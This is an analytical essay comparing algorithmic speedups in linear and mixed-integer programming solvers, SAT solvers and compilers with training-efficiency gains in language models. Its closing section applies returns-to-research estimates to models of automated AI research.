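Compilers had less room to improve. Scott notes that they already used sophisticated methods for generating code in the late 1950s. Timings by Kapoulkine show that the main gains came early. For three algorithms in his library, turning on standard optimization in the 2010 version of LLVM made the code 2.9 times as fast by the geometric mean, and the next ten years of releases added 8 percent.

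The amount of waste left to remove doesn't explain the gains in MIP after 2001. Solvers already had presolve, cutting planes and a good dual simplex method, yet they became another 50 times faster. Compiled programs still contain plenty of waste, but waste leads to progress only if researchers in the field have a way to remove it. In the matrix multiplication example, programmers gained a factor of 27 by rewriting the C code, even without running it in parallel.

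### Shrinking an exponential search

The comparison of LP with MIP since 2001 is the closest thing to a controlled experiment in this record. Koch and colleagues tested both on the same machines, with solvers from mostly the same companies, and the speedup for MIP was more than five times as large. Faster LP methods can't account for the difference, because even if the LPs inside the MIP search had also become nine times as fast, a factor of 5 or 6 would remain unexplained.

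The search tree probably explains most of the difference. A technique that shortens every branch by a tenth makes a tree with 20 levels 4 times smaller and a tree with 40 levels 16 times smaller. LP solvers have no such tree. The effect of tree depth also explains why the hardest MIP problems gained most. Grace found the same pattern in SAT, where times fell by 9 percent a year on problems that had first taken less than a second, 14 percent on those that had taken up to 100 seconds, and 24 percent on longer ones. As in MIP, some of this difference is luck.

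Koch and colleagues describe a typical life cycle for a mixed-integer programming (MIP) problem. Better algorithms first make it solvable, then algorithms and hardware together reduce the time needed to solve it, and once it is easy, nearly all further gains come from hardware.

LP solvers' early speedup of 3,300 times shows that large gains are possible without an exponential search to shrink. Compilers do face exponential searches, such as choosing the best set of function calls to inline, but they have gained much less because their progress is usually measured by the speed of the compiled program. A perfect search would improve that speed by perhaps tens of percent. A large reduction in search helps the measured speed only when the search takes up the time being measured.

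### Unused theory

CPLEX's tenfold gain in 1998 came largely from thirty years of published ideas that vendors had ignored. Linear programming (LP) had a smaller backlog of unused ideas. Carlton Lemke proposed the dual simplex method in 1954, but it became a general-purpose LP method only around 1990.

SAT solving had no comparable delay between publishing an idea and implementing it. Clause learning was published as part of a working solver. Chaff, also a working solver, introduced watched literals and a branching rule that took little computation. Both solvers brought large gains.

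A large body of theory may also turn out to be useless in practice, so nobody could have predicted the 1998 gain by counting unused theorems. Khachiyan's 1979 proof that LPs can be solved in polynomial time used the ellipsoid method, which encloses the solution in a series of shrinking ellipsoids. The proof was a landmark in theory, but according to *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023), no implementation of the method has performed satisfactorily despite serious attempts.

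The backlog explains the timing of MIP's gains better than their size. If vendors had adopted each idea soon after its publication, the same total gain would have come gradually from the 1960s onward.

### New hardware for old ideas

Some methods could not be used at all on early machines. The IBM 7094, which ran the first commercially used branch-and-bound code in the 1960s, stored its data on tape. Bixby quotes one of the developers, Max Shaw, who recalled that the solver therefore had to follow each branch to the bottom before going back up the tree. Solvers in the 1970s could choose which branch to examine next. GPU methods for LP are a recent example of how hardware affects which methods can be used.

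The benefit of SAT preprocessing can depend on the hardware. Fichte and colleagues ran Knuth's DPLL solver with and without a preprocessor on a 1999 machine and a 2019 machine, using the same time limit. On the 1999 machine, it solved 4 problems with the preprocessor and 6 without it, so a test on that machine alone would have suggested that preprocessing was useless for this solver. On the 2019 machine, it solved 45 with the preprocessor and 4 without it.

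Cuts and presolve already worked on the computers of the 1980s, so something other than slow machines held back MIP before 1998. More recent hardware has suited MIP less well. Chip makers now add processor cores, which let a solver examine more cases at once, while better algorithms leave fewer cases to examine. Koch and colleagues say that hardware and algorithmic progress reinforced each other more in the past.

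Faster machines also give compilers time for longer searches, but LLVM's longer compile times brought little extra speed in Kapoulkine's test.

### Freedom to change the method

An LP solver may use any method that finds an optimal solution, so when barrier methods overtook the simplex method on large problems, vendors added them. A compiler, by contrast, has to keep the programmer's method unless it can prove that a replacement gives the same results. Kapoulkine hand-wrote four short routines in his library with vector instructions. Given ordinary versions of the same routines, LLVM's 2020 compiler vectorized none of them, and GCC 10 vectorized only one.

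This is the best explanation for the gap between compilers and the other fields. It also fits the difference between what the compiler and the programmer contributed in the matrix multiplication example.

A restriction on the method limits how much a field can gain, but a field without one may improve quickly or slowly. LP developers were just as free to change their methods between 2004 and 2015, when their solvers hardly improved.

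Since 2001, MIP has gained more than LP, and both have gained far more than compilers. The search tree and the freedom to change methods together explain most of this ranking. Explaining the 1990s also requires weak starting programs and theory that had not yet been put to use. With only four fields and five explanations, another combination of explanations could fit the record about as well.

### Bursts and steady gains

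Smaller steps contributed more to the MIP speedup than the more memorable large jumps did. Bixby's test covered twelve CPLEX versions, which gives eleven steps from one version to the next. The two largest steps, in 1994 and 1998, multiply to a factor of about 55. The other nine supplied the remaining factor of about 530 in the total of 29,000, an average doubling at each step. By this measure, the two largest steps contributed 6 of the 15 doublings. The total is inflated, as the MIP record showed, but the inflation affects the smaller steps as well as the large ones.

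Later speedups were smaller. *Enabling Research through the SCIP Optimization Suite 8.0* (2023) reports that version 8.0 of SCIP, an academic solver, was 17 percent faster than version 7.0, or 12 percent faster on problems that both versions solved. It would take about fifteen consecutive gains of 17 percent to equal the CPLEX speedup of 1998.

Many of the bursts came from transferring existing methods. CPLEX's ideas came from academic papers, Racket adopted another language's compiler, and the 2005 SAT winner combined a new preprocessor with an existing solver. Clause learning, the main exception, was a new idea. Transfers are somewhat easier to foresee than inventions, since an outsider can check whether a field's standard programs lack techniques that already work elsewhere. Steady gains depend more on having a team that can test many small changes, though in compilers they have stayed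 tiny for decades even with large teams.

### Did experts know when a field was mature?

The simplex method's fastest gains on record came after the mid-1980s, so the best-known judgment of this kind, that the method was mature by then, was badly wrong.

MIP researchers had been pessimistic too. Bixby recalls years of disillusionment with MIP as a practical tool, beginning in the 1970s. He believes that before 1998 the leading researchers would have said that no general solver with default settings could handle a significant share of difficult real problems. This is weak evidence, because he is guessing what other people would have said and he had helped to prove them wrong.

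Koch and colleagues were pessimistic about GPUs in 2022 because GPUs are designed for dense matrices, whereas solvers depend on extremely sparse ones. Gurobi took a similar view in 2023, but by 2025 it had a GPU solver in public testing.

Other negative judgments held up. Proebsting's forecast for compilers was, if anything, too optimistic. In 2012 Bixby wrote that the standard LP algorithms had barely improved since 2004, and the pause lasted about three more years. Marques-Silva and Sakallah had a reasonable case for saying that SAT solving had seen no recent breakthrough, although their claim was only about the past.

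Experts seem to have been good at recognizing that current methods were improving slowly, but poor at predicting whether a rival method would arrive. A judgment that a field is mature may therefore be useful for predicting the next few years of progress, but it is of very little use for predicting the next twenty. These cases can't show how often experts are right, since people retell the story of the 1980s because the experts were wrong.

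### Two wider surveys

Grace's survey also covered chess and Go, factoring, physics simulations and machine learning. It found that gains from algorithms were 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from hardware. Chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, and roughly half of that came from faster machines.

The range of 50 to 100 percent is a loose summary. The MIP algorithms in the survey doubled in speed every year, faster than hardware, so their gains exceed that range. For SAT, Grace's summary gives 5 to 15 percent a year, but in the paper's tables, solving time fell 19 percent a year for industrial and handcrafted problems and 12 to 29 percent for random ones. The factoring record grew by about 5.5 digits a year over two decades. The computation used for each record also grew about ten-thousandfold, and Grace could not separate the effect of better algorithms from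 that of more computation.

In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) used a much larger sample of 113 algorithm families from 57 textbooks. A family is a group of methods for the same problem, such as sorting a list. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if it reduced the worst-case number of operations by more than a constant factor. Just under half of the families showed little or no improvement, while 14 percent improved by more than 1,000 percent a year on average, usually because a problem that had needed exponential time became solvable in polynomial time.

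The results depend heavily on n, the size of the problem:

| Problem size | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6 percent | 18 percent |
| 1 million | 15 percent | 30 percent |
| 1 billion | 28 percent | 43 percent |

A better algorithm often gives a larger speedup on larger problems. In nearest-neighbour search, for example, replacing a method that takes n steps with one that takes log₂(n) steps cuts the number of steps by a factor of 15 when n is 100 and almost 4 million when n is 100 million. LP and MIP solvers also gained most on large or hard problems, so any average speedup depends on the problem sizes in the test set.

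Some algorithm families stopped improving because they had reached a theoretical limit. One example is finding the stretch of a list of n numbers with the largest sum. The first published method, in 1977, took time proportional to n³. Researchers reduced this to n² and then n log n within two years, and to n in 1982. No method can improve on that by more than a constant factor, because it has to read the whole list. Across all families, progress was fastest in the 1970s, when researchers improved 34 percent of known families, and slowed afterwards. Sherry and Thompson could not tell how much of the slowdown came from reaching such limits, from ideas becoming harder to find, or from researchers moving to approximate methods.

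The study is a poor guide to solvers, though. It counts a change from one exponential running time to another as no improvement, because a very large problem would take too long to solve either way. The 50-fold gain in MIP and the change from DPLL to clause learning would therefore count as zero, while the impractical ellipsoid method would count as a major advance for LP. Since 31 percent of the families started with exponential or worse running times, some that "never improved" may have seen large practical gains.

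For other problems, the method seems sound. Sherry and Thompson reconstructed actual step counts for the first and last algorithms in 65 percent of the families, and the improvements nearly matched those from the simplified formulas. They warn that the remaining families could be different, because the steps in more complicated algorithms are harder to count and the simplified formulas are more likely to leave out a large number of them.

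The two surveys also differ on how steady progress was. Grace found fairly smooth curves over several years, while Sherry and Thompson found large, infrequent jumps, with an average of only 1.44 improvements per family after the first algorithm. The findings differ mostly because timing records include the many small improvements that worst-case formulas don't capture.

### Selection of the fields

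In 2010, the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology wrote that in many areas, gains from algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from faster processors. Sherry and Thompson point out that the supporting data came only from linear solvers. Grace notes that MIP attracted attention because it had sped up so much. The early LP and MIP figures also came from Bixby, who sold solvers. So these records were probably chosen at least partly because the fields did well.

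A similar bias can affect the choice of problems within a field. Grace reproduces a set of SAT problems that Marques-Silva had selected to illustrate fast progress. One took 1,805 seconds to solve in 1994 and 0.01 seconds in 2001, a speedup factor of about 180,000. On the repeated competition problems, the factor was 1.5 every two years. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first includes the introduction of clause learning and may include faster hardware. Even so, Grace's advice to prefer tests planned before anyone knew the results is sound, and the competition figure is the better estimate of how fast SAT solvers normally improve.

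Compilers probably entered the discussion because their progress was so slow, which is what made Proebsting's law famous. Comparing fields known for unusually fast or slow progress will exaggerate the typical difference between fields.

The more recent solver rates look less exceptional. Since 2001, LP has improved by about 12 percent a year and MIP by 22 percent. Both rates fall within the range of medians that Sherry and Thompson found for different problem sizes, whereas LP's 66 percent a year from 1988 to 2004 is far above it. The comparison is rough because the solver rates come from timing programs, while Sherry and Thompson counted operations in the worst case. Textbook problems may also have improved more than typical ones, since textbook authors have a reason to prefer problems with interesting algorithms.

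Researchers in all four fields also have the advantage of being able to measure success by timing. Grace warns that easily measured qualities may improve faster than others, particularly when the measurements guide the work. Software whose quality is harder to measure may therefore have improved more slowly than solvers and compilers.

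## Machine learning's algorithmic gains compared with those of solvers

A solver speedup is easy to define because the old and new versions solve the same problem. Machine learning methods produce models that can differ in quality as well as in the computation used to train them, so researchers choose a level of performance and compare how much computation each method needs to reach it. By this measure, machine learning has improved much faster than solvers have since 2001, but much of the difference disappears in experiments that hold the scale of training fixed.

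### Measuring training efficiency

Training a language model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, until it predicts the next word or word fragment of a text well. The usual measure of quality is the loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model assigned to the word that came next. −ln(p) is 0.69 for a word assigned a probability of one half and 1.39 for one assigned a quarter, so a lower loss is better. Researchers count training computation in floating-point operations, the basic steps of arithmetic on decimal numbers.

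The direct way to measure algorithmic gains is to pick a performance target, list the models that reached it, and see how fast the smallest amount of computation used to train one fell. Companies often keep their training computation secret, so few models qualify and the resulting trend can be absurd. Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, February 2026) mentions a trend line that implied a 30,000-fold gain in one year.

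The other method fits a scaling law, a formula for how the loss L falls as training computation C grows:

L = E + A · C^(−α)

E is the part of the loss that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. Such a formula lets researchers calculate how much computation an old method would need to match a new model, even if nobody has trained the old method on that scale. The same idea works for test scores. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much computation to train as GPT-3 but scores far higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Epoch AI uses the relationship between computation and MMLU scores among GPT models to convert that improvement into a gain of 2 to 5 times a year.

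### Estimates from 2020 to 2026

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) fitted a scaling law to image classifiers and found that training efficiency doubled every nine months. Ho and colleagues (2024) took a similar approach to hundreds of language models and estimated a 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023 and a doubling every eight months.

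Ho's model assumed that all laboratories had equally good software at any one time. Parker Whitfill argued that this could bias the result, because laboratories with more computation may also have better methods. He said the true growth rate could be as low as one ninth of Ho's estimate. Ho has since called this argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

Newer estimates disagree even more. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained old and new kinds of language model and extrapolated to larger scales. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, also ran experiments but reported gains only at a small scale. At the other extreme, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* fitted trend lines to the cheapest models at each level of capability and averaged them with subjective weights.

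| Estimate | Method | Gain per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Fixed target, image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7 | 15 months |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Fitted law, image classifiers | 2.5 | 9 months |
| Ho and colleagues | Fitted law, language models, 2012–2023 | 2.8 | 8 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Experiments, extrapolated, 2012–2023 | 2.1 | 11 months |
| Patel and Han | Experiments at a small scale, 2019–2025 | 1.57 | 18 months |
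| Epoch AI | Ho's best guess for all stages of training | 10 (2 to 50) | 4 months |
| MIRI | Cheapest model at each level | 60 | 2 months |

The two highest figures include gains that the others leave out. Ho's guess covers post-training, the later stages in which a model learns to follow instructions and reason. MIRI's figure measures how fast developers match an existing capability, and they can take shortcuts such as distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the capabilities of the earlier model BERT with 3 percent of the training computation, but it could not have been made without BERT.

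Comparisons between individual models can mislead too. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many test scores on a common scale, notes that GPT-5, released a month after Grok 4, performed about as well with a fifth of the training computation. That gap mostly reflects a difference between the two companies, since methods don't improve fivefold in a month.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites three sources that imply a doubling every six to eight months. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because one figure is Ho's fitted trend, another is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, and the third is for the cost of running models, not training them.

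### What Gundlach and colleagues took apart

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads text one word at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read. It was the standard design for language models before the Transformer, which was introduced in 2017 and can use all the earlier words in a passage directly. Gundlach and colleagues asked how much of the 22,000-fold gain they could account for by undoing the changes of those years.

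They started with a Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and replaced one component at a time with an older alternative. They measured the computation each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Newer component | Older alternative | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling numbers before each layer's main step | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting parameters | SGD, a simpler rule | 1.67 |
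| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a function applied inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler form of rescaling | Layer normalization | 1.09 |
| Cosine or linear schedule for step sizes | Inverse square root schedule | Under 1.05 |

Multiplying such gains together overstates progress. The product implied that undoing all the changes since 2017 except the switch to AdamW would reduce efficiency by a factor of 3.55, but the measured factor was 1.33, or 2.7 when comparing single training runs instead of fitted curves. With the step from the LSTM included, the product was 21.7 and the measured gain was 7.9. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would perform worse than it did in a Model T. Koch and colleagues likewise found that the parts of a MIP solver interact too much to divide the total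 speedup among them.

Other papers' estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into fragments, and mixture of experts (a design that uses only part of the model for each word) raise the total to about 76. Ho's estimate is almost 300 times as large.

To explain the gap, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a scaling law to each:

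LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7 · C^(−0.067)

Transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2 · C^(−0.093)

The Transformer's exponent is larger than the LSTM's, so its advantage grows with scale. An LSTM needs 7.9 times as much computation as a Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3 and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. According to the formulas, every tenfold increase in the Transformer's training computation multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. A Transformer with most of the changes since 2017 undone had nearly the same exponent as the modern one, so those changes, taken together, give about the same gain at every scale.

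A second change, in how developers divide computation between model size and training text, also matters more at larger scales. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any extra computation on a larger model. Under their formula, a developer with ten times the computation would train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that model and text should grow about equally (the "Chinchilla" result). The gain from this change, by a formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive, is 1.0 at 10¹⁹ operations, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²², and about 46 at 10²⁵.

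Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for the scale of training in 2023, the gains since 2012 are:

| Change | Gain | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 8.5 |
| Kaplan's to Chinchilla's balance of model and text | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Everything else, including mixture of experts | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Total | 3,360 | 11.7 |

Ho's estimate is still 6.5 times larger. The researchers suggest that better data, errors in the exponents or many small innovations they did not test could explain the difference.

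### How far to trust the extrapolation

The total is very uncertain. If the gap between the two exponents were 25 percent smaller or larger, with the loss at 10¹⁶ operations unchanged, the total would be 485 or 35,860. The range is narrower in doubling times, from about 9 to 15 months. In February 2026, Epoch AI described the study as finding a gain of over 20,000 at 10²³ operations, and complained that the researchers were "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude".

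An LSTM is also harder to test fairly than an old solver. Koch and colleagues could run a 2001 solver as shipped, but an LSTM has to be retrained on modern data, with settings that nobody in 2012 chose for that purpose. One such setting is dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. A small LSTM reached a loss of 6.5 with the dropout that earlier researchers recommended, and 5.9 without it. By the fitted LSTM formula, getting the same improvement from computation alone would take about eight times as much, a factor as large as the whole gain measured over the LSTM at small scale. The researchers left dropout off, but they acknowledge that a thorough search might find other settings that narrow the gap.

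Even so, the two scale-dependent changes made up most of the gain in every variation tested. The exact total is unreliable, but the conclusion that a few ideas became more valuable as training runs grew is much more reliable.

### Harder problems and larger training runs

Solver speedups depend on scale too. CPLEX, for example, gained 528-fold on the hardest MIPs but only 12-fold on average. In both fields, a better method changes how fast the computation required grows with scale, so the speedup has no single value.

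A 528-fold solver speedup cuts a 27-hour run to about three minutes, and the user with the hardest problem gets the largest gain on an ordinary computer. The two scale-dependent changes in language models give a gain of about 1,300-fold, but only to someone who can still run 1.3 × 10²² operations after the saving. At 10¹⁶ operations, all the changes that Gundlach and colleagues studied give a gain of only about 20-fold, which they compare with a 32-fold gain from ten years of Moore's law.

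Growth in training budgets can therefore look like algorithmic progress. Suppose a developer keeps using one design, a Transformer with mixture of experts, and increases its training computation 4.1-fold a year, the historical average for notable models. The design's efficiency appears to grow by 63 percent a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with an ordinary Transformer, because it is always twice as efficient as the ordinary Transformer. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* makes the same point. Similarly, an unchanged modern solver would seem to improve if a researcher compared it with the first CPLEX on harder problems every year.

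The measured gain from new machine learning methods can depend on how much computation is used in the comparison with old ones, though less so when the old methods are recent. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an invented example of a company that trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. If the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the 2026 model, the gain is 3.3-fold. The company could instead train a model with the new methods and only 10²⁵ operations. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match that model, the gain is 2.5-fold. Davidson guesses that companies usually do the first calculation. Publishing both would show how much of their progress depends on using more computation.

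### Better data

Better training text may be the largest source of progress in language models at small scale, and solvers have no equivalent. To represent each stage of progress from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han chose a published recipe for building and training a model and a public collection of text. They trained models on combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ operations, and scored the models on ten fairly easy tests. Better text improved efficiency 12-fold over the six years, and better recipes improved it 3.7-fold.

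Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent, because adding a recipe effect to a data effect explains 88 percent of the variation in test scores. But the gains overlap a great deal in terms of computation. Multiplying them would give a 44-fold gain, but the measured joint gain of 1.57 times a year comes to only 15-fold.

The 3.7-fold gain from recipes equals 24 percent a year, or a doubling every 3.2 years. MIP solvers improved by 22 percent a year from 2001 to 2020. With text and scale held fixed, research on language model algorithms therefore looks about as productive as research on MIP solvers. The match is partly a coincidence, because the yearly figure depends on which recipes Patel and Han chose and how well they tuned them. Their experiments also leave out methods that help only in large models, as well as the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, which came before 2019.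 But they are the closest thing machine learning has to Koch and colleagues' comparison of old and new solvers, and they show no sign of the 3- to 10-fold yearly gains in the headline estimates.

The data gain may not carry over to large models, which have the capacity to also learn from mediocre text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to train on the same pages many times. Most of the collections were selected from the same archive of web pages, which limits how much better a selection can get.

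Among the four older fields, compilers come closest to using data in this way. In profile-guided optimization, a more representative record of a program's earlier runs makes the compiled program faster. AutoModSAT similarly fits a SAT solver to a set of problems. But both methods improve a program that already works, whereas a language model needs training text to work at all.

### Fixed tasks and exact checks

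The best match for a solver test is the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a language model as fast as possible. According to *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT*, a summary of an analysis by the evaluation group METR, contestants must reach a fixed loss on a fixed collection of text using eight H100 GPUs. They set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, and the public archive includes their code. As in a solver test, the target and hardware are fixed, but the model is small.

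Other targets are less reliable. In Patel and Han's tests, a varied collection called the Pile did far worse than the older OpenWebText. They think this is probably because the Pile includes patents, program code and medical papers, while the tests are about ordinary English prose. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss depends on the test text and on how a model splits text into fragments, so companies' figures aren't comparable.

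MIP is the closest analogue to language modeling, because the primal integral in the MIPfeas benchmark also measures the quality of answers that may be imperfect. But the primal integral compares each solution with a known optimum, whereas researchers can only estimate the unavoidable loss E for language models. The estimates that Gundlach and colleagues list for several collections of web text range from 1.68 to 2.01. SAT is the least similar, because an assignment either satisfies the formula or doesn't.

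### Training costs and running costs

A speedup in a solver reduces its users' running time. A language model uses computation once in training and again whenever somebody uses it, and developers can reduce one amount by increasing the other. Compilers are the best analogue here, because they also do work once to save time on every later run. LLVM's developers accept slower compilation to get faster programs. Similarly, according to Patel and Han, leading developers train models on up to 100 times as much text as would be most efficient for training, because a smaller model trained on more text takes less computation to use.

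Reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps, make the opposite trade-off. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to such models improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in training computation would have, but these models take much more computation to run. Counting only training computation would make the shift look like a gain with no drawback.

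The cost of running models has also fallen fast. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) found that the cost of reaching a given test score fell 13-fold a year from 2023. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that it fell 5- to 10-fold a year, but only about 3-fold after adjusting for cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. The 3-fold figure is better for comparison with solver speedups, because studies of solvers also separate algorithms from hardware and ignore what vendors charge.

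### Abilities that earlier programs lacked

Progress in MIP most closely resembles the way machine learning gains new abilities, because new solvers solved many problems that no old solver could solve within a day. Progress in LP is a poor match, because old LP solvers could solve every problem in the test set with enough time and memory.

An old MIP solver would, in most cases, eventually have found the same answer as a new one. But a language model trained only to predict text may never learn to do what a later training method makes possible, however much computation it gets. Gundlach and colleagues note that if an old method stops improving with more computation, the efficiency gain over it is undefined.

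Post-training often adds abilities without changing the loss. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss after their initial training but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. The fitted trends and small experiments in the table above mostly miss such gains, so they may understate recent progress.

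### The cost of trying an idea

A solver developer can test a new rule on archived problems overnight. The SATLUTION project tested 70 rounds of changes to whole SAT solvers for $11,000 to $15,000. Small machine learning experiments also take little compute. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final ones in three days on eight older GPUs.

But a small experiment can give the wrong answer. By their formula, a team that compared Kaplan's and Chinchilla's advice at 10¹⁹ operations would have found no difference, although the better advice yields a 3.7-fold gain at 1,300 times that scale. Some methods may even harm small models but help large ones. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) therefore treats computation for experiments as a separate, essential input to research.

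The closest parallel is in LP, where a researcher who tested PDHG on small problems and a desktop computer would have rejected it, because it needs large problems and a GPU to do well. A milder example comes from SAT, where the preprocessor helped Knuth's DPLL solver only on the newer machine. In both fields, though, a researcher could run the larger test within hours or days on hardware that a university can afford.

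### Large ideas and stored-up ideas

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, one design change accounted for 8.5 of the 11.7 doublings in language models. SAT solvers are the closest match, with a large jump from DPLL to clause learning and a smaller one from preprocessing. MIP solvers look different because their many modest releases together contributed more than their two largest.

Recent OpenAI data may have a parallel in MIP, however. In November 2026 the company published loss figures for 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. These figures reflect both larger training runs and better methods, so they don't give a rate of algorithmic progress.

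The forum post *gw's Shortform* (2026) offers an explanation for the fast rate. It argues that OpenAI failed to enlarge its initial training runs for two years, then applied the research accumulated over that time all at once and scaled up. CPLEX 6.5 owed its tenfold gain to a similar backlog. The explanation fits the timing, but OpenAI has published nothing that tests it, and the sample of code was small. If it is right, the fast rate will last only until OpenAI has used up its backlog and its spare computation.

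### The case that no field is a good analogue

Each of the four fields resembles machine learning in different respects, but none resembles it on data. A more serious objection to the comparison is that a solver speedup and a gain in training efficiency may not be the same kind of quantity. Koch and colleagues could change only the program while keeping the problems and the machine fixed. In machine learning, the methods, text, tests and amount of computation all changed together, and the measured gain depends on each of them.

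The usual formula treats capability as the product of algorithmic quality and training computation, which hides how far algorithmic gains depend on the computation available. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme alternative in which better algorithms help only while there is enough computation to use them. Solvers don't have this limit, since CPLEX 6.5 was faster on the computers its users already had. If language models are close to the alternative, a doubling time for their training efficiency partly measures how fast companies bought chips, so comparing it with a doubling time for MIP solvers reveals little about relative algorithmic progress.

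This is a strong argument against carrying over growth rates from one field to the other, but a weaker one against comparing research at a fixed scale, where the rates for MIP solvers and model recipes were so similar. Nobody knows whether the rates would stay similar for larger models. Repeating Patel and Han's comparison at 10²² operations would help settle the question, but each training run would take 1,000 times as much computation as their largest.

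## What the solver record implies for automated AI research

AI companies want their models to take over AI research. If they succeed, better software would provide more or better AI researchers, which would then improve the software further. Whether this loop speeds up or fades depends on r, the returns to research effort. Few estimates of r for software have been published, and several of them come from SAT solvers, linear programming (LP) and chess.

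### The acceleration condition

Suppose AI systems do all the research on their own software while the stock of computers, c, stays fixed. Let A be the software's efficiency, measured by how many AI researchers of a given quality those computers can run. Research effort is then I = cA, and the Jones law becomes

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ c^λ A^(λ − β)

If λ is greater than β, growth speeds up as A rises. That is the same as saying that r, which equals λ/β, is above 1. If r is below 1, growth slows down. Each doubling of A multiplies the time needed for the next doubling by

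2^(β − λ) = 2^(λ(1/r − 1))

With λ = 1, this factor is 1.19 when r is 0.8 and 0.79 when r is 1.5. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next ones take:

| Doubling | Months if r = 0.8 | Months if r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 2nd | 14.3 | 9.5 |
| 3rd | 17.0 | 7.6 |
| 4th | 20.2 | 6.0 |
| 5th | 24.0 | 4.8 |
| 6th | 28.5 | 3.8 |
| 7th | 33.9 | 3.0 |
| All seven | 150 | 47 |

At a constant pace, seven doublings would take 84 months. With an r of 1.5, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within 58 months. That is impossible, so r would have to fall at some point.

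The value of r determines whether progress speeds up, and λ affects how sharply. With λ = 0.3, the seventh doubling takes 16 months when r is 0.8 and 8 months when r is 1.5.

An r below 1 doesn't rule out a large burst of progress either. Suppose automation makes research eight times as fast at the start, so that the first doubling takes 1.5 months instead of a year. With r = 0.8 and λ = 1, progress returns to its old pace only after 12 doublings, a gain of about 4,000-fold. Those doublings would take under five years instead of twelve.

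### Where SAT, LP and chess enter the debate

In this argument, the solver and chess estimates are evidence only about r, not about how fast AI software improves today or how much automation would speed it up at first.

Epoch AI gives the most weight to the Stockfish estimate of 0.83, which is just below the threshold of 1. The original SAT estimate made values well above 1 look more plausible, but a value near 2 is more reasonable for SAT. The LP record is compatible with values above or below 1.

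The threshold also has no direct meaning for a solver, because a faster LP solver does not do LP research. Epoch AI makes a similar point about its machine learning estimates, which measure the efficiency of training rather than of running a trained model. An r of 1.3 for LP describes how quickly improvements became harder to find as effort grew. That figure is relevant to AI only if improvements to AI software become harder to find at a similar rate.

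Stockfish's effort measure is a count of tests, so 0.83 is the return to computation for experiments. Using that number in the loop also assumes that the amount of testing grows in step with software efficiency, which may not happen if hardware is fixed.

### Forethought's case for acceleration

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), which builds on work by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, doesn't start from solvers. It starts from the computer vision estimate, which it considers the best data available, and adjusts it in five steps:

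| Step | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better training also produces more capable researchers, who are worth more than extra copies | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and similar methods bring further gains | 4 |
| Computation for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger machines on which new ideas start to work | 1.7 |
| Returns decline before full automation arrives | 1.2 |

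The final figure has a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and Forethought puts the chance that progress accelerates at about 60 percent. Its best argument is the first adjustment, because the simple loop counts only copies, and research that makes models more capable should be worth more than research that makes them cheaper to run. The size of that adjustment is a judgement based on small machine learning experiments and studies of human productivity.

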